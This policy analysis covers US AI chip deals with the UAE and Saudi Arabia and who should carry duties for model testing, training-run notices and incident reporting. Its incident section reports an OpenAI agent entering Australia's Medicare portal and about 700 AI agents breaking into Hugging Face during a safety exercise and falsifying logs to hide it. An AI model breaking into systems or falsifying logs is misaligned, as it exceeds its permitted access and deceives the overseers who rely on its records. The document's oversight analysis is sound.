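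The agreements bring chip makers large orders. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain during Trump's Gulf tour, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Nvidia and Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would hold back innovation and economic growth. They were objecting to limits on chip sales, which is little evidence of their views on safety duties, though a seller has an obvious reason to prefer fewer conditions.

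The influence may not last as long as its supporters hope. MGX has put more money into a Paris data center whose main customer is the French AI developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets both investments as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

Still, supporters of the current terms can reasonably argue that Washington could wait until its partners depend on American systems, then use that influence to ask for model testing. But Washington has been giving up leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that American leverage was probably the greatest it would be for years. Since then, BIS has let G42 buy chips without a licence, at least until April 2027.

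### American developers and the Gulf's own models

Under the Action Plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, is to work with American developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House starts with American models because the United States leads, so dangers that appear in them are probably a preview of what its adversaries will have later. That is a good reason, and it applies to partners too. If Gulf developers are well behind, tests on American models should give warning of what Gulf models will be able to do.

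Gulf developers do appear to be well behind. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research centre, released Falcon 180B. By TII's figures, the model has 180 billion weights and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token, so the training run took about:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

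The largest version of TII's Falcon-H1, from May 2025, has 34 billion weights and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives almost the same total number of operations. Each run used less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while the largest American runs in 2025 used more than 10²⁶, according to outside estimates.

The other Gulf developers have also released fairly small models. G42 built Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip company Cerebras. Humain's main model, the Arabic-language ALLaM, has 34 billion weights. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights built on Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MBZUAI has since trained its own base model with 70 billion weights.

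Size and computing power are only rough guides to a model's ability, and they don't show how many months it lags behind the frontier. But none of these models looks like a frontier model. The evidence from 2026 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Just Security reports that G42 lacks the talent and capacity of the big American cloud companies, and that Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training even before the war.

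The premise is therefore right about who makes the most capable models now. It is less reliable as a forecast, because the Gulf's record mostly predates its large chip orders, and either company could use its 35,000 chips to repeat the Falcon 180B training run within a day.

K2 Think also complicates the premise, because an Emirati team built its first version on Qwen, a Chinese model. The Action Plan asks CAISI to evaluate adversaries' models as well as American ones, but if CAISI found something dangerous in Qwen, no published agreement would oblige MBZUAI or G42 to act on the finding.

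Even a model made by a US company has not necessarily been shown to be safe. Under the plan, CAISI evaluates models in partnership with developers, but the plan does not require a company to submit a model or hold back a release. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. Its models would then count as American, whether or not anyone in the United States had tested them.

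### Critics who want stricter security

Many of the deals' critics share the administration's focus on China and think the terms are too weak. In May 2025 members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips and oblige chip makers to report diversion. Just Security objects that the UAE gained its new status in July 2026 without any visible new security commitments. It adds that earlier limits on remote Chinese use of the chips ended with the licences that contained them. The November rule may have closed some of these gaps.

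Adamson suggested in April 2025 that the UAE could earn better export status by meeting "specific safety and security requirements". But the minimum terms she lists (regular reporting, vetting of personnel and checks on customers) are all security conditions.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* names the misuse of advanced models as one of the risks, but its detailed proposals concern China and the use of Gulf money. It proposes that Washington ask the Gulf states to limit investment in Chinese AI companies, such as the $400 million funding round for the developer Zhipu that Aramco's venture arm joined in 2024. Washington would also ask their governments to replace Chinese cloud services, including the Tencent service behind the UAE's TAMM government platform. Gulf money would also help build American cloud infrastructure in poorer countries.

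Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judge a deal by the number of chips, who receives them, the security measures and the concessions from the other side. They prefer that large shipments go to several companies, or to joint ventures with American firms, rather than to a single state-backed company. In return, Washington could ask the Gulf states for concessions outside AI, such as ending joint military exercises with China, stopping support for certain armed groups or backing American positions at the United Nations. They don't list tests for dangerous capabilities. They do want "guarantees of continued U.S. control over AI governance", which could include testing, but they don't explain what Washington should do with that control.

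Their concern about chip numbers may explain why testing is missing. Like the administration, they expect frontier development to stay mainly in the United States, but they want to limit chip exports to ensure it does. A limit would make an untested frontier model from G42 or Humain less likely. But their threshold of 400,000 H100-equivalents applies only to chips held by Saudi and Emirati companies, so an American developer could still train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. Any duty to test that model would have to come from somewhere else.

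## The case for writing AI safety duties on recipient governments into the agreements

The UAE could promise Washington that nobody will release a frontier model from an Emirati data center without testing it, and then write that rule into its own law. If it broke the promise, it would lose access to new chips. Washington can't attach the testing duty to each shipment, because G42 currently needs no licence for its chips. An Emirati law could also cover chips that a licence wouldn't, such as those that arrived years ago or came from China.

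### Proposals to trade chips for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a group of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Each member would regulate frontier AI on its own territory, to a common standard aimed only at preventing global catastrophes. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The members would negotiate the standards together, and outside experts and other members would check how well each state applied them. The group could expel a state that fell short, cutting off that state's access to frontier hardware and software.

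To join, a country like the UAE would have to pass a law, accept outside evaluation and monitor its largest cloud providers to see who might be developing frontier models. O'Keefe left the standards open because nobody knew how to solve all the safety problems, but he thought testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment was a good start.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which participating countries would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states whose frontier AI rules an international agency had certified. These rules would require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe how they protect the model from theft, report large data centers and cloud computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. He expects these duties to grow, so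 that companies might one day need permission for a training run instead of only having to give notice.

Belfield names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lack such rules and might resent the condition. He answers critics that export controls already restrict chips worldwide, so an agreement would at least offer countries a way to get more of them. That was a fair answer when he wrote the paper in September 2024, but it is much weaker for the UAE now because G42 already has the access that certification was supposed to earn. Washington would have to threaten to take that access away, and the obvious time to do so is April 2027, when G42's approval expires. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, so offering access in exchange for certification could work there.

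*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar plan, in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The paper also suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states behind the frontier to sign. None of these certifying bodies exists, so a Gulf agreement would need a substitute, most likely CAISI, which would make the American government both the examiner and the seller's government.

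Chavez comes closest to proposing terms for the Gulf deals. He wants agreements between governments to limit computing power and how the recipient may use it, and company contracts to apply those limits day to day. He worries, among other things, that an operator could start with 100,000 licensed chips and add a few thousand at a time until the site is far larger than anything American officials reviewed. A duty to give notice of large training runs would help, because it would depend on what the operator's customers do with the chips, regardless of how many small deliveries they arrived in. But Chavez doesn't propose tests for dangerous capabilities.

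Two other proposals would attach the conditions to the chips and require little of the recipient's government. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposes letting a company in a less trusted country buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the chips have certified security features, but only 200 if they don't. The features could include location checks or a mechanism that slows down chips used for prohibited training. Exporters would have to tell BIS immediately about any tampering, and BIS could revoke the certificate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes tamper-resistant modules that would let governments check compliance wherever a chip ended up.

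This approach would suit a country whose government Washington doesn't trust to enforce a law. It could even limit large training runs. But no feature of a chip can show whether a developer tested its model properly. The incidents Burga wants exporters to report are attacks on the security features, so his rule would not require a report if an AI agent running on an intact chip broke into a hospital's computers.

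### Draft terms for the three duties

No published proposal sets out these duties clause by clause for a Gulf agreement. The table adapts O'Keefe's and Belfield's ideas to a deal between two governments, and its deadlines are illustrative.

| Term | Testing frontier models | Notice of large training runs | Reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The developer tests the model, and the host government forbids its release until the results are in | The developer files a notice, and the operator confirms how many chips it has booked | The developer or the operator, whichever learns of the incident first |
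| Trigger | A plan to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or built on such a model | A plan for a run of more than 10²⁶ operations, including any part of it in other countries | An AI system breaks into outside computers, escapes its operator's control or helps someone prepare a mass-casualty attack |
| Deadline | 30 days before release | 30 days before the run starts | First notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident, and a full account within 15 days |
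| Who receives the information | The host authority and CAISI | The host authority, which sends CAISI a summary | The host authority, CAISI and the government of any country harmed |
| What follows a breach | The host fines the developer and bars data centers from running the model | The host orders the operator to stop the run | The host fines the company that kept quiet |

In all three cases, the host government would deal with a company that broke the rules. The US would act only if the host government failed to, by refusing new licences or, in G42's case, removing the company from the approved-entity list.

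It is hard to decide which models the testing clause should cover. O'Keefe would leave a model to national policy if it lacked capabilities that add meaningfully to large-scale risks, but someone has to test the model to find that out. Belfield uses computing power as a stand-in for risk because governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it. This measure is crude because a company can start from someone else's finished model, as MBZUAI and G42 did with K2 Think, and use very little computing power. The clause would cover the new model only if the original was above the computing threshold.

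The results could themselves be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker who obtained it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) distinguishes between information that the British and American testing institutes should clearly share with institutes in other countries and information that they should probably withhold. Under a Gulf agreement, the developer's home government could receive the full results, while the other government received only a finding on each risk and a list of safeguards. An American developer in Abu Dhabi could probably accept that. For a Saudi model, however, Washington would be relying on Saudi officials to assess the full results honestly.

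### A training run on 35,000 chips

Suppose Humain used all 35,000 GB300s allowed by its November 2025 licence for one training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, and with 40% of that speed achieved in practice, the run would come to:

35,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The assumed speed is about right for 16-bit numbers, which developers often use in training. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and such chips run about half as fast on 16-bit ones. At the 16-bit speed, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that could train entirely with 8-bit numbers would get about twice as many.

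The number of processors is less certain, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit that combines two graphics processors with one general-purpose processor. The Commerce Department wrote of "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 processors for each company. Chavez, too, uses GB300 for a single graphics processor. The figure of 70,000 in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* is the sum of the two companies' allowances, so it doesn't suggest that each GB300 in the licences is a pair. GB300 in the licences probably means a single processor. If it means the paired unit, the total rises to 6 × 10²⁶.

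On either count, Humain could pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold also used in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. With single processors, this would take about 33 days using every chip, or 100 days using about 11,600. Running every chip for 100 days would provide about 15 times as much computation as Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 80 times as much as Falcon 180B used. That would have been close to the largest American runs of 2025, but is probably some way behind the frontier now. Humain would also need the data and researchers to use that computing power well.

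Thirty days' notice shouldn't burden a developer much. Belfield points out that frontier runs are long and expensive, and that companies already plan them carefully and assess the risks beforehand. The clause has to count the whole run, since a developer could otherwise do half the training in Abu Dhabi and half in Texas and stay under the threshold in both. It should also apply to a run that starts small and grows, with notice due as soon as the developer expects to pass 10²⁶. Catching a developer that didn't file would take some way of monitoring the chips.

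### The Medicare case and the channel with China

In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data, an incident mentioned in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The portal was part of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told Australia on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

Under a 24-hour reporting rule, the Australian government would have known about the access in August. The rule would not have made OpenAI discover the access any sooner, because the 24 hours start when the company learns of it. A clause in the US–UAE agreement would have applied only if the agent had been running in the UAE. Even then, a clause requiring reports only to the UAE and US governments would have left Australia waiting, so the draft terms also require reports to the government of any country harmed.

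The clause also has to cover unreleased models. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A duty to test before release would not have required anyone to report that attack.

Washington recently accepted the general idea in its dealings with China. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House said that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement from Beijing, which kept the word AI. The announcement gave no starting date. It also did not explain which incidents would count or what each side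 would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November.

That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

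No country that receives American chips under these agreements is publicly known to have a similar channel. A reasonable explanation is that rivals need a dependable way to explain themselves, because one might mistake an accident for an attack, whereas Emirati and American officials can already call each other.

But officials can only pass on what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Triolo suggested that an agent getting into websites without authorisation would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The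 Medicare case would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A clause with the UAE would also have to set a threshold, and Triolo's wider one seems better for a first notice because a company may not know within 24 hours how much harm its agent has done.

### Whether host governments have the staff

Few governments employ people who can judge whether a developer has tested a model properly. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have AI universities and government bodies for AI, but neither country was on Belfield's 2024 list of members of the international network of testing institutes. The UAE has also avoided strict AI regulation so as not to discourage investment. Any authority in either country that received developers' reports would therefore be fairly new to judging them.

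The notices would need the least expertise. If Humain used all 35,000 chips for training all year, it could finish at most eleven runs of 10²⁶ operations, and it would probably attempt only one or two, so a small office could read the filings. Belfield similarly argues that, worldwide, regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Incident reports are less predictable, and Triolo thinks a channel would need some dedicated technical staff.

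A shortage of expertise would mainly affect testing. CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could run the first tests alongside Emirati or Saudi staff. O'Keefe includes help with building domestic capacity among the benefits that members of his group could choose. Chavez would have the United States do more of the work where a partner's institutions are weak and, if the main risks remained, would refuse access until someone found a solution.

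The US government is also short of staff, however. Chavez writes that the agencies responsible for export licensing and enforcement lack specialists, and he wants AI officers at important embassies. Burga calls BIS "chronically underfunded and understaffed", so he would make chip companies prove that their own security features work. CAISI has more relevant skills, but it would also need more staff for this work.

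The regulator's independence is probably a bigger problem than its staffing. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Under the testing clause, officials of his government would decide whether to hold back his company's model. O'Keefe admits that his plan works best when private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. He warns that states may be lenient with their national champions and may be even harder to persuade to regulate systems they build themselves. An outside tester would make a bad result harder to ignore, but if the Saudi government released the model anyway, the United States could do little except stop the chip sales.

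### Whether a training limit would hold the recipient back

Gulf governments might suspect that a safety limit on training runs was really a commercial one, meant to protect America's lead, and they would have some evidence for it. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep developing secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to ensure that they "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". An unnamed official quoted in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said that the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful AI training facility in the UAE by 2029.

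At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Gulf states are on much better terms with Washington, but they have large ambitions too. Chavez reports that Saudi officials describe Humain's Nvidia chips as a sovereign asset for training national models.

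A duty to give notice is much easier to defend than a cap, because the training run can still go ahead. The duty would apply to American developers in Abu Dhabi as well as to G42. It would not have covered the Gulf's best-known models, since training Falcon 180B took about 1/26 of the threshold computing power. Humain might still object to showing the American government its plans early, so the summary for CAISI could cover the size and dates of the run and the protection of the weights, and leave out the model's design.

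If Washington capped training runs in the Gulf but left American developers free to exceed the same limit at home, however, the suspicion would be largely correct. A cap that applied to everyone until they had shown that a run was acceptably safe would be more convincing, and Belfield's regime could eventually impose one. That would require a much wider agreement than one with the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

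Supporters of these bargains would also offer the recipient something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, considers sharing resources, access and profits. O'Keefe's suggestions include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. Much of this is meant for poorer countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that states share deliberately. The Gulf purchases mostly spread benefits through markets. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for their chips and hardly need cash. They would probably value a dependable supply and a say in where the thresholds are set more.

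When G42's approval comes up for renewal, Washington could offer several years of access in exchange for the three duties. A state could collect the benefits and then abandon the agreement, a risk O'Keefe raises about benefit-sharing in general. Losing access to newer chips would hurt a state at the frontier, as Belfield argues, but the chips already in its data centers would keep working for years. Washington could reduce the risk by approving chips in batches, each only after the host government had passed the necessary law or shown that it was enforcing it.

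## The case for placing the duties on US cloud operators instead

Microsoft already runs a cloud service in Abu Dhabi, and the US government can give Microsoft orders without negotiating with the UAE. Placing safety duties on the American companies that operate data centers in the Gulf might therefore be the quickest way to introduce such duties there. These companies are subject to American courts, and they know who has rented their chips and for how long. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia would have to pass a law first. BIS may not have enough power over cloud services to impose the duties, but Congress could impose them by law.

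### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should require companies that supply computing power to protect models from theft, keep records of how customers use the chips, check who the customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work under anti-money-laundering rules.

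Suppose a customer books 30,000 GB300s from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. At the 16-bit speed used earlier for Humain, the most that the customer could do is:

30,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations

At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so Microsoft would know from the booking that the customer could pass a threshold of 10²⁶. It would still have to find out whether the customer was training a model or serving one to the public. Heim and colleagues think an operator can probably tell from data it already collects, such as power use and the traffic between machines. A customer could disguise a training run, but this would probably slow it down. The customer could hardly falsify the number of chips and hours on the bill. If the customer had not given notice of the run, Microsoft could withhold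 the chips until the customer did so.

Microsoft normally can't see a customer's code or data, so it can't check whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let customers prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually solve this problem, but in 2024 it still needed more development.

BIS already relies on what operators know about their customers, though for security reasons. Its remote access rule of November 2026 requires a licence to export chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that gives companies based in China and certain other countries large amounts of computing power. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A data center near that limit has to track how much computing power it gives each customer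 from those countries, and it could keep similar records of every customer large enough to train a frontier model.

### Four ways to run a Gulf data center

Chavez compared four arrangements in October 2025. The table follows his account, with later changes discussed below it.

| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who runs the service | Who trains the models | Who can switch off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
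| Microsoft's Azure service in G42 facilities | G42 | Microsoft | G42 and other Azure customers | Microsoft can close an account, and G42 can close the building |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American companies, probably OpenAI and Oracle | Probably OpenAI, though the plans are not public | The American companies can stop the service, and G42 can close the building |
| AWS–Humain AI Zone | Not public in October 2025 | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business | Humain | AWS can close an account, and the owner can close the building |
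| Humain's Nvidia clusters | Humain | Humain | Humain | Humain |

Microsoft has clearer control than any other American operator. A duty on Microsoft would also cover the chips it can now bring into the UAE without a licence.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the large campus planned under the US–UAE framework. The United States had not yet authorised its chips in October 2025, but a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador, quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the campus, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that Khazna expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026. But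 in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

The Iran war may change the design of the rest of the 5-gigawatt plan. Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the plan into a network of smaller sites. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, but a developer might still spread one over several sites with different operators, each of which would see only part of the run. BIS already counts computing power across "linked data centers" in its remote access rule, and a rule on training runs could do the same.

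The strikes also put records at risk. AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), so an operator that must keep records of training runs should store a copy in another country.

In Saudi Arabia, AWS and Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in their AI Zone. AWS would run the cloud service, and Humain would build and run Saudi models on it. Chavez found no published security agreement between the companies and no agreement between their governments like the US–UAE framework. The AI memorandum came a month later, but a duty on American operators would cover AWS even without it.

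Placing the duties on US cloud operators would not cover Humain's own clusters. Nvidia sells Humain the chips and software, but Humain runs the service, so no American operator could count the chips in a training run or close a customer's account. The US government could refuse to license Humain's next shipment, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

### Who could carry out each duty

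The next table shows what each party would know about the three duties and what it could do.

| Duty | Developer | Operator | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Has the model, and can test it, fix it or delay its release | Can't see whether anyone tested the model, but can demand proof before hosting it | Depends on what others report, but can forbid the release |
| Notice of large training runs | Knows the size of the whole run in advance, including any part in other countries | Sees the chips and hours booked on its own systems, and can hold them back | May notice the demand for electricity, but not its purpose, and can order a halt |
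| Reporting serious incidents | Has the fullest record of what its model did, and can withdraw the model | May see an attack leaving its network, and can cut off the customer | Hears from victims on its territory, and can investigate |

Operators are best suited to checking developers' notices of training runs, because they can compare them with their own records. Testing has to remain mainly the developer's job. Microsoft could refuse to host a frontier model without a certificate from CAISI or another outside tester, but it would be relying on the tester's judgment.

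Whether a cloud operator notices an incident depends on the kind of attack. It might well notice hundreds of agents attacking one site, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but it could easily miss a single agent getting into a government portal, as one did with Australia's Medicare, because a few unauthorised requests can look like ordinary traffic. The developer would therefore need its own duty to report incidents.

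The operator's check is less useful if the operator and developer are the same company. If OpenAI both ran the service at Stargate UAE and trained its models there, it would be checking its own notices. If Oracle ran the service, a second company would have records of the chips and hours. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company that supplies computing power to itself, so that it can't avoid them by calling a training run internal use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) also suggests that large technology companies keep records of their in-house computing, which would at least give a government inspector something to examine.

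### How much computing power the duties would cover

A split reported in 2025 would give American companies in the UAE 400,000 chips a year and G42 100,000. If that split holds and all the chips are of the same type, duties on American operators would cover 80% of the new computing power without requiring a foreign government's signature.

But the other 20% is still enough to train very large models. On the same assumptions as in the earlier Humain example, G42 could use one year's share of chips for a 100-day run of:

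100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations

It would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

The 80/20 split may also never happen, since BIS set no quantities for either G42 or the American companies in its July 2026 rule. Stargate UAE's place in the split is unclear too, because G42 owns the site but American companies are supposed to run the service. In Saudi Arabia, if Humain runs all 35,000 of its licensed chips itself, duties on American operators would cover none of them.

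Washington could also place the testing, notice and reporting duties on American developers. Those renting chips from G42 or Humain would then still be covered, though without the operator's independent check. The biggest gap is a Gulf developer training on a Gulf company's cluster, where neither party is American. Other customers might also move to Gulf-owned clusters to avoid the paperwork. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise go wherever oversight is weakest. If the duties fell only on US operators, developers might just need to switch to another data center in Abu Dhabi to avoid them.

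### Reaching clusters run by Gulf companies

Washington could ask G42 and Humain to accept the same duties as American operators. In February 2026 G42 announced a voluntary plan to secure American AI chips in its data centers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the plan would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The plan would let American policymakers see that nobody was "improperly" accessing the clusters that G42 owns and uses.

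The plan is a security measure, so a G42 team training a frontier model on G42's own chips would count as a legitimate user. But a system that lets American officials monitor access might also show them the size of a training run. If so, G42 could perhaps report large runs without building a new system.

The Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS set up in 2024, could make such reporting compulsory. It approves foreign data centers for chip shipments in advance, in return for audits, inspections and reports on how they use the chips. Chavez found no Gulf company in the programme in October 2025 and suggested making membership a requirement for very large projects. He warned that the programme doesn't necessarily show American officials how a data center divides its computing power or how customers train models. BIS would have to add a duty to report large training runs. G42 would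 have little reason to join now, because it needs no licence.

Chavez would rely more on agreements between companies where an American company runs the data center, and more on stricter export rules and agreements between governments where the host country has more control. For safety duties, this would mean binding Microsoft and AWS directly and asking the Emirati and Saudi governments to cover G42's and Humain's own clusters.

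### Confidential work and conflicting laws

Even when an American company runs the service, some customers will object to the company reporting on them. An Emirati ministry might train a model on police records using Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could tell CAISI the size and dates of the run without looking at the records, but the ministry might consider even those details a state secret. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell to foreign governments.

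Suppose the UAE then made it a crime to give a foreign government information about the ministry's computing. Microsoft would have to break either American or Emirati law. Chavez describes American companies abroad as caught between US national security rules and host countries' demands for control. He thinks the host country may win such a conflict because it has authority over the physical site. A US order to shut down a training run could face the same problem, especially if the customer were the host government.

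Washington could avoid much of the conflict by limiting notices to the customer's identity and the size and dates of the run. The UAE could also promise not to punish operators for filing them. That promise would have to go into an agreement between the governments, so duties on American companies would still need some help from the host state.

### Whether G42 could become a "US company"

If G42 and Core42 became "U.S. companies" before their approval expires in April 2027, the US government might gain authority over Gulf clusters that duties on US cloud operators would otherwise not cover. BIS did not define "U.S. companies", so lawyers have little basis for judging which firms qualify.

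Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reads the phrase as a requirement to become "U.S.-headquartered". Akin Gump quotes the phrase without committing to a meaning, as does *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at another law firm. Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls Amazon, Microsoft and the other approved American companies "U.S.-headquartered", but uses a different term for G42. BIS may have wanted a looser test, or the drafting may have been careless. EnterpriseAM asked BIS for comment and got no reply.

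The possible meanings would have different effects on safety duties:

- If G42 only incorporated a parent company in Delaware, Washington could give orders to the parent. The Emirati subsidiary running the data centers might remain a foreign company, so the law would have to cover foreign subsidiaries explicitly.
- Moving the headquarters to the United States would also bring senior managers within easier reach of American courts, but the problem of the subsidiary would remain.
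- If an American company bought a majority of G42, it could order G42 to comply. A sale to Microsoft would also solve the chip problem, because the July rule approves Microsoft's subsidiaries.
- Putting only the sensitive parts of G42 under American control would cover those parts. G42 could still train a large model elsewhere in the company if that part had enough chips.

In each case, the US government would first have to create the duties. American law already applies to Core42's data centers in New York and Minneapolis, regardless of who owns them. Applying the duties to its clusters in Abu Dhabi would be harder.

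G42 also has a commercial reason to remain Emirati. It sells "sovereign AI", the promise that governments and important industries can use its computing power while keeping legal and political control. American investigators with a warrant can obtain data that US companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" the company's pitch to these customers.

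The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure G42. She told EnterpriseAM that the rule leaves open whether the companies would need an American headquarters, parent company or shareholders. She thinks this uncertainty will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. If she is right, G42 will probably stay Emirati and ask for an extension, and duties on American operators will still not cover its clusters.

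## The case for relying on company commitments to responsible AI

G42 has already said it will test its models, so it could have to do so while remaining an Emirati company and running its own clusters. In February 2025 it published a policy that calls for checking whether its most capable models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for stopping development of any model it could not secure. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have similar policies, and Microsoft says its contract with G42 covers responsible AI as well as security. Someone who trusts these promises could conclude that the companies have already made the safety commitments that the governments left out of their agreements.

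A company's promise is worth more if it is binding and public, if it specifies a threshold, if outsiders can check it, and if someone has a remedy when the company breaks it.

### Responsible AI in the Gulf partnerships

When Microsoft bought its stake in G42 in April 2024, it announced a binding agreement to ensure the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". Microsoft (2024) also said that both companies would comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The promise to obey the law adds little on responsible AI, because no American statute at the time required developers to test frontier models and the UAE has avoided strict AI regulation.

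Microsoft used similar language in November 2025, when it raised its planned spending in the UAE for 2023 to 2029 to $15.2 billion. The National's *Microsoft to invest $15.2bn in the UAE between 2023 to 2029* (2025) reports that the company had worked with both governments to meet standards on cybersecurity, export control and responsible AI. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft commits $15.2B to accelerate UAE's AI future* describes the standards on responsible AI as binding too. Neither article gives an example of what the standards require.

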